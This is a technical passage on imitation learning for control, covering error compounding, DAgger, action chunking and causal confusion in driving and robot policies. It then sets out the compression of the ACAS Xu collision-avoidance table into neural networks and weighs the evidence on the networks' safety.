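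NVIDIA's PilotNet applied the same idea with far more data. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) calls the system DAVE-2, and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) covers its later history under the name PilotNet. The network had about 250,000 parameters and turned the image from one front camera into a steering command 30 times a second. The engineers collected about 72 hours of human driving. Extra cameras on the left and right recorded what the road would look like from an off-center car, and the engineers labeled those images with steering that would correct the car's position within two seconds. Bojarski and colleagues write that without such images the car would slowly drift off the road.

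On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. In simulated tests, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds. At that rate, 98% would mean 12 interventions an hour, or one every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without any interventions. This was a striking result for a network trained only on images and steering angles, but it depended on a person ready to take the wheel. Bojarski and colleagues called for methods to verify the network's robustness.

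### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the drift can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step spent off the road. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The argument runs as follows:

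1. Until its first mistake, the copy follows the expert's path. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the copy's error rate at that step on the expert's states.
2. After a mistake, the copy may be in states that no recording contains, where its training puts no limit on its errors. At worst it pays 1 for every remaining step, which is at most T.
3. Summing over all the steps, the expected extra cost is at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T). The average of the εₜ is ε, so the sum in brackets is Tε.

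This gives

cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts how long its consequences can last.

If ε = 0.001, the copy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. At PilotNet's 30 decisions a second, T = 1,000 steps take about 33 seconds. If mistakes are independent, the copy's chance of completing those steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The bound on the extra cost is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000, which is uninformative because no controller can cost more than that. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 10, the error rate would have to be at most one in 100,000.

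The true cost can be lower than the bound and still be serious. If every step from the first mistake has a cost of 1, the expected extra cost in this example is about 368, more than a third of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems in which the cost grows with T².

Many tasks make it easier to recover from a mistake. For example, a driver who steers slightly wrong can correct it a moment later. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that if the copy errs with probability ε on the states that the copy itself visits, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, the bound in the example falls from 1,000 to 5. But behavior cloning measures the error rate on the states that the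 expert visits, so it does not provide the ε required for this bound.

### DAgger: asking the expert again

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for obtaining that smaller error rate. It works like this:

1. Record the expert and train a first copy.
2. Let the copy control the machine, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what action they would have taken in each of those states.
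4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the copy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take over at random steps, so that a poor copy doesn't fill the data with states that no later copy will reach.

A round with gusts would record the scooter's tilts of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.87 as it fell. The expert would respond to these tilts with torques of about −0.57, −0.59 and −0.61, and the next network would learn to apply those torques instead of −0.14.

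Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the copies satisfies

cost(copy) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error of the best single network, chosen in hindsight, on the states from all N rounds. If u stays fixed as the task gets longer, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The proof assumes that the expert can recover from the copy's mistakes; otherwise u may grow with T. Some network of the chosen type must also agree with the expert in nearly all the states that any copy reached, or ε_N is large. The training method must do nearly as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best fixed choice. Ross and colleagues obtain this from a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum that training can find, but a neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex. The result above also assumes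 unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, their basic theorem needs on the order of u²T² rounds, or a million for T = 1,000 and u = 1, though they expect a finer analysis to reduce this. Even then, the bound is on an expected cost, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

In practice DAgger needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues trained simple linear controllers for a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.* the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get free. Controllers trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert's advice for those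 situations was added to their training data, so they learned to escape.

The expert for Mario was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it could choose actions for any number of situations. A person does this more slowly, and partly trained networks must control the machine to find the situations the person needs to judge. For a car, de Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that such a network gets into. DAgger therefore suits simulators and experts that are programs, such as the controllers that later sections compress into networks.

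### When the length of the task stops mattering

The T² bound long served as an argument for questioning the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behavior cloning can do much better than the bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic loss. The copy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training minimises the sum of log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the action that the expert took. Let Π be a finite set of candidate controllers, n the number of recorded runs and R the largest possible total reward. For an expert whose action depends only on the state and the time step, with no randomness, the copy satisfies

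reward(expert) − reward(copy) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. T does not appear.

The proof uses the probability that the expert and the copy disagree somewhere during a whole run, instead of at a single step. The two follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. In the example with 1,000 steps it is 63%, so the copy loses at most 0.63R. Foster and colleagues show that this probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n however long the runs are.

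This result depends on three conditions. The expert must be one of the candidates. The copy must use the same parameters at every step, because a separate network for each step would make log |Π| grow with T. The total reward must also stay bounded, because if each step can earn up to 1, R = T and the loss grows linearly. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no method can improve on linear growth in general, even by questioning the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's loss did not increase with the length of the task. They caution that questioning the expert may still help when the expert is not among the candidates.

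The theorem is more useful for explaining how the loss scales than for certifying a particular network. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each is one of 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11,000. With that many candidates, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of R would take about nine million recorded runs.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the copy choosing exactly the same action as the expert. That is reasonable when the actions are "climb" or "descend", but a network that outputs a torque will almost never match the expert's value exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that even for functions of one variable, a learner can reduce its average error to 1/n while its worst-case chance of an exact match stays at zero. The 63% in the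 example then becomes 100%, and the bound guarantees nothing. Counting near misses as matches doesn't solve the problem, because small differences can grow.

They can grow exponentially, even when everything about the task looks harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the plant is stable by itself, the expert keeps it stable, and both are smooth. A learner can reach a small average error εₙ on the expert's states. Yet the copy's extra cost in operation is at least a constant times

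min(1.05ᵀ · εₙ, a ceiling)

The ceiling depends on how sharply the copy's output may vary. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings and returns a "simple" controller, meaning a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that doesn't depend on the state.

A pair of one-dimensional plants gives the idea:

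- Plant A: x⁺ = 0.5x + u, with the expert u = −1.2x
- Plant B: x⁺ = 0.5x − u, with the expert u = 1.2x

Both plants settle if left alone, and each also settles under its own expert, following x⁺ = −0.7x. With the experts swapped, each plant follows x⁺ = 1.7x and diverges. If x is zero throughout the recordings, the two cases look identical, so the learner has no way to determine which expert to copy. In this example, always outputting zero would be safe for both plants. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction has more dimensions, and in it outputting zero would contradict the recorded actions, while any simple controller that matches the recordings closely will destabilise one of the possible plants.

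When a plant is unstable by itself, like the scooter, no method that learns from recordings alone avoids exponential growth in the worst case, whatever kind of controller it returns.

Ordinary behavior cloning limits the extra cost if the recordings are spread widely enough over the states around the expert's path. Engineers who know the plant can also limit it by considering only copies that keep the plant stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially with the copy in control, the extra cost is at most a constant times the average error on the expert's states. A good imitation score does not bound the expected cost by itself, but it would if combined with a proof of this kind of stability.

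All these growth rates describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking robot had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task. Someone judging a controller may not be able to tell from the recordings alone whether its errors will grow on the plant it has to control.

### Action chunking and added noise

Many recent robot controllers predict a short sequence of actions, or chunk, and carry out several of them before measuring the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can help, even though feedback normally corrects errors. If the plant is stable, errors fade by themselves, and the danger comes from an imperfect copy of the demonstrator that keeps reacting to them in the wrong way.

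Suppose a copy has learned plant B's expert but is running plant A. If it measures the state at every step, an error x grows to 1.7x, 2.9x, 4.9x and 8.4x. If it instead plans four actions at once, it uses the states plant B would go through, x, −0.7x, 0.49x and −0.34x, and makes each action 1.2 times the corresponding state. On plant A these actions produce errors of 1.7x, 0.01x, 0.59x and −0.12x. The error is about an eighth of its original size when the copy next measures the state, and each further chunk of four actions shrinks it by the same factor.

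Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for stable plants. If the copy would stabilise the plant it has implicitly learned, and the chunks are long enough, the deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action doesn't bring this benefit.

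The plant must be stable for this to work. On the scooter, an error grows by a fifth at every step without feedback, so it more than doubles over a chunk of four steps. Robot arms usually meet the condition because the network outputs desired positions and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them, so the arm and controller together are stable. Even then, the robot doesn't respond to anything new until the chunk ends.

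For unstable plants, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions before the machine carries them out, in some of the demonstrations. The recording keeps the action that the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the errors caused by the noise, so the recordings include those corrections. On the scooter, the tilt stays below 0.2 without noise, but noise of up to 0.3 per step can push it towards 0.6. If the recordings reach a tilt of 0.5, a copy that holds its output constant beyond that point applies −0.35, which brings even a tilt of 1 back to 0.85. Some demonstrations should stay free of noise, because training only on noisy ones leaves a lasting error.

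Adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations requires only one round of data collection, and in a simulated running task it worked about as well as DAgger, which queries the expert repeatedly. ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose decades earlier. But the guarantee again covers only average performance, and on a real machine the noise must be small enough for the expert to keep safe control.

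### Causal confusion

A copy can also match the expert's recorded actions with a rule that fails in other conditions. On a windless day the scooter's tilt halves at each step, so the expert's torque halves too. A network that receives its own previous action as an input can reproduce every recorded torque after the first by halving the previous one, without using the tilt. Once the scooter is upright and the torque is zero, the network keeps outputting zero. If a gust then tips the board by 0.1, the network does not correct the tilt, and the scooter falls 13 steps later. More windless recordings would not fix this, because the halving rule fits them too.

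De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's recorded braking well but is useless on the road. Covering the dashboard makes the network drive better, even though it has less information. They call this problem causal misidentification, though it is more commonly known as causal confusion.

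In one experiment, researchers trained two networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The network that received the car's recent path as an extra input was better at predicting demonstrations held back from training. When driving, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other network, though the results varied widely.

Pomerleau trained ALVINN, an early neural network for driving, on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

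De Haan and colleagues address this by finding out which inputs influence the expert. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a controller for each subset. Then they either run these controllers and compare the rewards, or ask the expert about states where the controllers disagree most. Asking the expert in this way takes far fewer questions than DAgger. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state instead of questioning the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they tested it on two simple control tasks.

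None of this has solved the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the "copycat problem", in which a network repeats its previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several more variants, such as a driving network learning that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the 2026 paper, each variant has so far needed either its own fix or the laborious general remedy of questioning the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

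### The limits of the expert

Every bound in this section compares the copy with the expert. If the expert sometimes crashes, a perfect copy crashes just as often. Human drivers have no safety certificate. Bojarski and colleagues asked theirs to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as they usually did.

Demonstrations also contain few of the dangerous situations that matter most for safety. If one kind of near-accident happens once in 1,000 hours of driving, 72 hours of recordings have about a 7% chance of including one. Recording 80,000 hours would capture about 80, but the network would also learn from any drivers who reacted badly. Shifted images and added noise teach the network to recover from small errors, but do little to prepare it for a skid or a child running into the road.

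Some systems no longer treat human driving as the standard. Wang (2026), in *DriveZero*, reports training a driving controller by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from real driving logs. With an added search over possible actions, the controller scored higher than a replay of the recorded human driving on all three sets of test scenarios. A replay can't react when simulated traffic behaves differently from the real traffic, so this result doesn't prove that the controller drives better than a human. A camera-only network then learned from the controller, without human trajectories. This network doesn't copy human habits, but it inherits any errors in the reward and the simulator.

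### Driving in 2025 and 2026

Training a driving network still usually starts with imitation, on a much larger scale than PilotNet's. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 hours of selected driving, more than a thousand times PilotNet's 72 hours. KE:SAI's own model has 68 million parameters and trains in under a day on a single eight-processor machine. It outscores Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in the AlpaSim driving simulator, so the volume of data is evidently not decisive for that score. KE:SAI names the copycat problem as one of two key challenges in training such models.

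Engineers increasingly follow imitation with reinforcement learning. *CLEAR* (2026) explains that most current vision-language-action driving models learn by minimising the distance between their planned path and the expert's, and that they often drive worse in closed loop as a result. The CLEAR system first imitates a large set of expert trajectories and then trains in a closed-loop simulation. As in DAgger, the network trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, but a reward replaces the expert's answers. Using a reward brings back the problems of averaged rewards and imperfect simulators.

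End-to-end networks, which like PilotNet turn sensor data into driving decisions, are now reaching the public. Wayve and Uber have begun offering rides in London using Wayve's end-to-end system under human supervision (Wayve, 2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Mercedes-Benz plans to build the system into production cars within two years.

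At an industry conference in September 2026, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said that earlier models imitated common driving well but struggled with rare cases absent from their training (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). He presented Alpamayo 2 Super, which reasons step by step about the situation. In the car, a compressed version runs alongside a conventional driving system, and a separate layer chooses between the trajectories the two propose.

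### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs a robot's movements. These policies learn largely from demonstrations, and they too are subject to causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites studies in which such policies tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction, or barely reacted when researchers changed its wording. One proposed explanation is that the images carry far more information than the short instruction, which leaves the instruction with little influence on the robot's movements.

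Robotics papers report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the task. Interpreting this rate requires knowing the test conditions. If each test scene allows only one sensible task, a policy that ignores its instructions can still score 100%. If the camera stays where it was during training, the score also doesn't measure how well the policy works from other camera positions.

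The success rate also depends on more than the network. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool, and varied only the chunk length, which is the number of predicted actions the robot carries out before its next observation. Slightly longer chunks raised the success rate drastically. A reported rate therefore applies to a particular combination of network, chunk length, low-level controller and set of starting positions. It also does not distinguish a harmless failure to grasp the tool from a failure that breaks something.

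## Compressing a lookup table into a neural network

If the expert is a computer program or a table, engineers can look up its action in any state instead of relying on recordings. They can therefore train a small network across the larger controller's whole operating range, which is called compression or distillation. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced its table of more than 2 gigabytes with networks about a thousandth of the size.

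ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration started as a successor to TCAS, the system that all large passenger and cargo aircraft carry. TCAS chooses its instructions using many hand-written rules. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain that the rules assume a standard response that real pilots do not always give. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers, which software calculates in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

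### Seven variables and five advisories

ACAS Xu describes an encounter between its own aircraft and another, the intruder, with seven variables:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the own aircraft's heading
- the own aircraft's speed
- the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
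- the previous advisory

The first five variables describe the encounter from above, and τ reduces the vertical dimension to a single number. The previous advisory helps keep advisories consistent, since an aircraft that has started to turn left should not turn right a second later without good reason.

The system picks one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" requires no action. The others are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Even a strong turn takes 30 seconds to change the heading by 90 degrees, so the system has to act early.

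The outcome to avoid is a near mid-air collision, usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011, *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*).

### Working backwards from the collision

The table is calculated from a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that reinforcement learning starts from. A near collision carries a large penalty, and alerts and reversals of direction carry small ones. Because the model gives the probability of every next state, software can calculate the best actions by dynamic programming instead of learning them by trial and error. It divides the states into a grid and works backwards from the moment of a possible collision.

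A toy example with one variable illustrates the steps. Suppose an intruder will pass in two seconds, and the state is its sideways distance in whole units. A distance of 0 when it passes is a collision, which carries a penalty of 100 points. Without a turn, the distance stays the same with probability 0.8 or shifts one unit left or right, with probability 0.1 each. Turning away from the intruder carries a penalty of 1 point. The turn adds one unit of distance with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect.

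1. At the moment of passing, distance 0 scores −100 and every other distance scores 0.
2. One second earlier, at distance 0, doing nothing scores 0.8 × (−100) = −80 and turning scores −1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −11. At distance 1, doing nothing scores −10 and turning scores −1.
3. Two seconds before passing, the calculation uses the best scores from step 2. At distance 0, doing nothing scores 0.8 × (−11) + 0.2 × (−1) = −9, and turning scores −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−11) = −3.

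In general, the score Q of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward (here a negative cost), the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. In flight, the controller looks up the scores for the current state and takes the action with the highest one. Each step of the calculation needs only the scores from the step before, so it takes account of every possible trajectory without listing them. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the table for an early version of ACAS X with only climb and descend advisories took about 10 minutes to calculate on a desktop computer.

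The resulting actions are optimal for the chosen model and cost function. As in reinforcement learning, the optimal controller therefore allows a small risk of collision if avoiding it would raise the total expected cost.

### Why the table had to shrink

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its developers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which occupy 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

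Modern hardware can easily hold that much. But getting regulators to approve new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on older avionics. They estimated that anything below 120 megabytes would fit.

Storing only the best advisory for each state would have met that target, since five options need three bits each and 120 million of them need 45 megabytes. However, the system uses the scores as well. Its sensors are imperfect, so it represents the situation as several possible states sᵢ with weights bᵢ, and chooses the action with the highest weighted score:

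a* = the action a that maximises Σ bᵢ Q(sᵢ, a)

In the toy version, suppose that one second before passing, the distance is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. At distance 2, doing nothing scores 0 and turning scores −1. The weighted scores are −8 for doing nothing and −2 for turning, so the aircraft should turn, even though doing nothing is best in the more likely state. A table that stored only the best advisory for each state could not support this calculation. The system also combines scores to handle several intruders at once, and its designers adjust the scores after the lookup to tune its behavior.

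Simpler kinds of compression did not work well enough. A linear formula had a root mean squared error of 17.9, about the standard deviation of the scores, so it was hardly better than always predicting the average. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes had errors above 3.0 and changed the best advisory in more than 6% of states. An earlier study by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried "origami" compression, which folds the table along its symmetries and merges parts that are nearly alike. The most accurate version changed only 0.34% of the best advisories but needed 813 megabytes. The smallest version needed 173 megabytes, which was still too much, and changed 11.6%.

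### Fitting the scores

The first successful network had seven inputs, one for each variable, and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes. Training ran through the whole table 1,200 times over four days.

The natural choice is to minimise the squared error between the network's scores and the table's. This gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory. In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. Suppose that the table gives weak left −2.0 and weak right −2.2:

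| | Weak left | Weak right | Sum of squared errors | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −2.00 | −2.20 | | Weak left |
| Network A | −2.15 | −2.05 | 0.045 | Weak right |
| Network B | −1.85 | −2.35 | 0.045 | Weak left |

The squared error is the same for both networks, although network A changes the advisory and network B does not. When Julian and colleagues trained with squared error, the network kept only 72 to 74% of the table's turning advisories.

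A loss function for classification would train the network to pick the right advisory, but not to reproduce the scores. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric version of squared error. It multiplies the penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, because these errors can change the order. Errors in the opposite direction keep the ordinary penalty. The factor for the best advisory is four times as large as for the others, since there are four others in every state. Network A would now have a higher loss than network B. With this loss function, the network kept 90 to 94% of the turning advisories.

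Over the whole table, the root mean squared error was 0.923, and the best advisory changed in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million out of 120 million. Turning advisories changed more often than average because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table and is easier to fit. If at least 6% of turning advisories changed but only 2% of all advisories did, at most about a third of the states can call for a turn. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, which compared five of the later, smaller networks with larger ACAS Xu tables. Agreement was 92 to 99% for "clear of conflict" and 57 to 70% for turns, though part of the gap may come from differences between the tables.

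The 2.02% also counts only changes in the single best advisory. In their earlier study, Julian, Lopez and colleagues found that a similar network changed the best advisory in 2.07% of states, but changed the identity or order of the best two in 23.83%. If the system averages scores over several possible states or adjusts them afterwards, it can end up choosing a wrong runner-up.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network nevertheless did better than the table. The rate of near collisions fell from 1.546 to 1.272 per 10,000 encounters, and the network gave fewer alerts and reversals. The percentage of changed advisories is a poor guide to how dangerous the changes are, as the origami tables also showed. One origami table changed 6% of the best advisories and had a near-collision rate of 1.296 per 10,000, mainly because it gave more alerts. Another changed almost 12% and had a rate of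 1.554, practically the same as the original table.

### From one slow network to 45 fast ones

The network was too slow. A table lookup only reads stored numbers, but a network uses all its parameters for every state, so evaluating it took about 50 times as long. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations every second on a much older processor.

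Julian and colleagues first tried pruning. They removed the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retrained the network after each round. Researchers in image recognition had removed 90% of connections without harm, but in this network both the score error and the share of changed advisories had doubled once 60% were removed. Because a pruned network also needs extra bookkeeping, the gain in speed would have been small.

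They then divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the nine values of τ and the five previous advisories, and trained a separate network on each. Each network had far less to represent, so it could be about 50 times smaller than the single large network, with six hidden layers of 45 units and roughly 11,000 parameters. Only one network runs for each state, so this approach was slightly faster than the table. The 45 networks together needed about as much memory as the large one, and each took two hours to train.

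With this division, a network trained for one value of τ gains nothing from the training of the networks for neighboring values. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the nine values as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. As τ counts down, the controller switches from one network to another, and nothing in the training makes their scores agree at the switch.

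The small networks matched the table well in plots of a few encounters but were clearly worse in simulation, with 1.846 near collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.472 for the table. The table's designers had updated it to reduce "split" advisories, where the system declares an encounter clear and then has to order another turn. Julian and colleagues traced the networks' worse results to two features of the scores.

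### Removing a jump in the scores

One of them was a penalty on "clear of conflict", meant to stop the system from ending an alert too early. It applies when the system has already ordered a turn and the two aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. Dynamic programming smooths other penalties by spreading them to neighboring states, but it doesn't spread this one, because once the system declares the encounter clear, the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and the penalty no longer applies. In a plot of the scores, the penalty forms a sharp-edged band where the score drops from about 0 to −15 or lower.

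A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it needs many of its units to imitate such an edge. A small network has few to spare, and the poor fit spread to states far from the band. The solution was to subtract the penalty from the training data and add it back to the network's output in flight. This is possible because a short formula determines where it applies. With the own aircraft at the origin and flying along the first axis, the intruder's relative position p and relative velocity w are

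p = (ρ cos θ, ρ sin θ) and w = (v_int cos ψ − v_own, v_int sin ψ)

If p is the intruder's position relative to the aircraft and w is its relative velocity, the two are closest after a time t = −(p · w) / |w|², at a distance of |p + tw|. For an intruder 20,000 feet straight ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 500 feet per second, t is 20 seconds and the distance is 0, so the penalty applies. Training without the penalty improved the fit everywhere, including at close range, and cut the near-collision rate to 1.564 in 10,000.

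### Retraining with online costs

There were still too many reversals because the asymmetric loss interacted with the "online costs", which are adjustments the system makes to the scores after looking them up. One of these adjustments lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns if the previous advisory was a strong turn, so that strong turns don't end too soon.

Suppose the table scores "clear of conflict" at −1.0 and strong left at −1.5, and the online cost is 0.8. The adjusted score for "clear of conflict" is −1.8, which is below −1.5, so the aircraft keeps turning. The asymmetric loss, however, favors networks that exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the rest. If a network gives −0.8 and −1.9 instead, it agrees with the table before the adjustment, but its adjusted score for "clear of conflict" is −1.6, which still beats −1.9, so the turn wrongly ends.

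Julian and colleagues therefore changed which advisory the loss function treated as best, and retrained the networks. They added the online costs to the table's scores before choosing the best advisory. The retrained networks' advisories matched the table's much better once the online costs had been applied to both.

### Ten million simulated encounters

The final comparison used 10 million simulated encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise. All four columns of rates are better when lower.

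| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| Without the penalty | 1.564 | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
| With online costs | 1.451 | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

Compared with the table, the final networks had a slightly lower near-collision rate, 3% fewer alerts and 17% fewer split advisories, but 16% more reversals. Kochenderfer and colleagues list reversals among the events to minimise because they can confuse pilots and make them distrust the system.

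Julian and colleagues conclude that the networks outperform the table on every measure except reversals, but the evidence for near collisions is too weak to support this. In 10 million encounters, the two rates correspond to about 1,472 near collisions for the table and 1,451 for the networks, a difference of 21. If the runs are independent, chance would typically make two such counts differ by about √(1,472 + 1,451), or 54. The first version of the 45 networks had about 1,846 near collisions, 374 more than the table, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance. The simulation therefore shows that the repairs removed most or all of a real increase in near collisions, but not that the final networks are safer than the table.

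Running both controllers on the same encounters makes the comparison more sensitive, because most encounters then end the same way for both. The comparison then depends on the encounters in which only one of the two had a near collision. A difference of 21 would be distinguishable from chance only if there were fewer than about 110 such encounters, and Julian and colleagues report only the overall rates, not this number. The event counts are also approximate. The earlier study weighted each encounter by how likely it was to occur, so a few heavily weighted encounters could shift the rate. Its encounters focused on near misses, so its rates are not estimates of the risk per flight.

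A network might perform better than the table it copies because its scores vary smoothly between grid points. The table uses the scores of the nearest point, so its advisories change in steps. In one simulated encounter, the networks advised a turn seven seconds before the table would have, and the aircraft avoided a near collision. In another, they advised the opposite direction from the table, again with a better result. But these are two selected examples, and a smooth function can also be wrong between grid points.

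An average can also hide harm. Bak and Tran point out that a system may prevent many near collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it. Julian and colleagues themselves write that "simulations are not enough to guarantee the network will behave correctly" in every possible state, and they propose checking it with formal methods. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) says of the 45 networks that ["we lack a proof that no collision can happen"].

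 That paper attributes the gap to the complexity of the networks.

### Errors at and between the grid points

The 2.02% and the 0.923 describe errors at the grid points, with every point counted equally, so they don't show where the 2.4 million changed states lie. Changes scattered along the boundary between "weak left" and "strong left" may do little harm, but a cluster of changes in states that an aircraft passes through just before a collision could be fatal. The scooter's network had its failures clustered in this way, in a narrow strip of tilts.

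Most real encounters fall between the grid points, where training has no table values to compare with the network's output. Two networks with identical scores at every grid point could therefore still recommend different turns between them. Each of the 45 parts of the table has about 2.7 million states in five variables, or roughly 19 values per variable. If the directions to the intruder were evenly spaced, they would be about 20 degrees apart, and the true direction could differ from the nearest grid value by up to 10 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that is about 3,500 feet to one side, or seven times the 500 feet that define a near collision. The real grid is finer in some areas and coarser in others.

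A bound on the score errors would limit the damage from changed advisories. Suppose the table's scores are exactly right for the model and the network's error is at most ε for every action in every state. Then the network picks an action whose true score is at most 2ε below the best action's, because in the worst case it scores the best action ε too low and the chosen one ε too high. These losses can add up over an encounter, so after T decisions the expected total loss is at most 2εT.

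Training provides only an average error, not a worst-case ε. Even if the worst error were no larger than the first network's average of 0.923, the bound for a one-minute encounter with 60 decisions would be about 111 points. That is more than six times the standard deviation of the table's scores, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

### The table has no safety proof either

Even a perfect copy of the table would not come with a safety certificate. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe the method as deriving the best logic "with respect to a probabilistic model and a set of performance metrics", so the table can perform badly in situations the model leaves out. In tests of an early ACAS X version, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that it gave 38% more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the model did not include such approaches. Those advisories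 were mostly unnecessary, but an omission could also affect safety.

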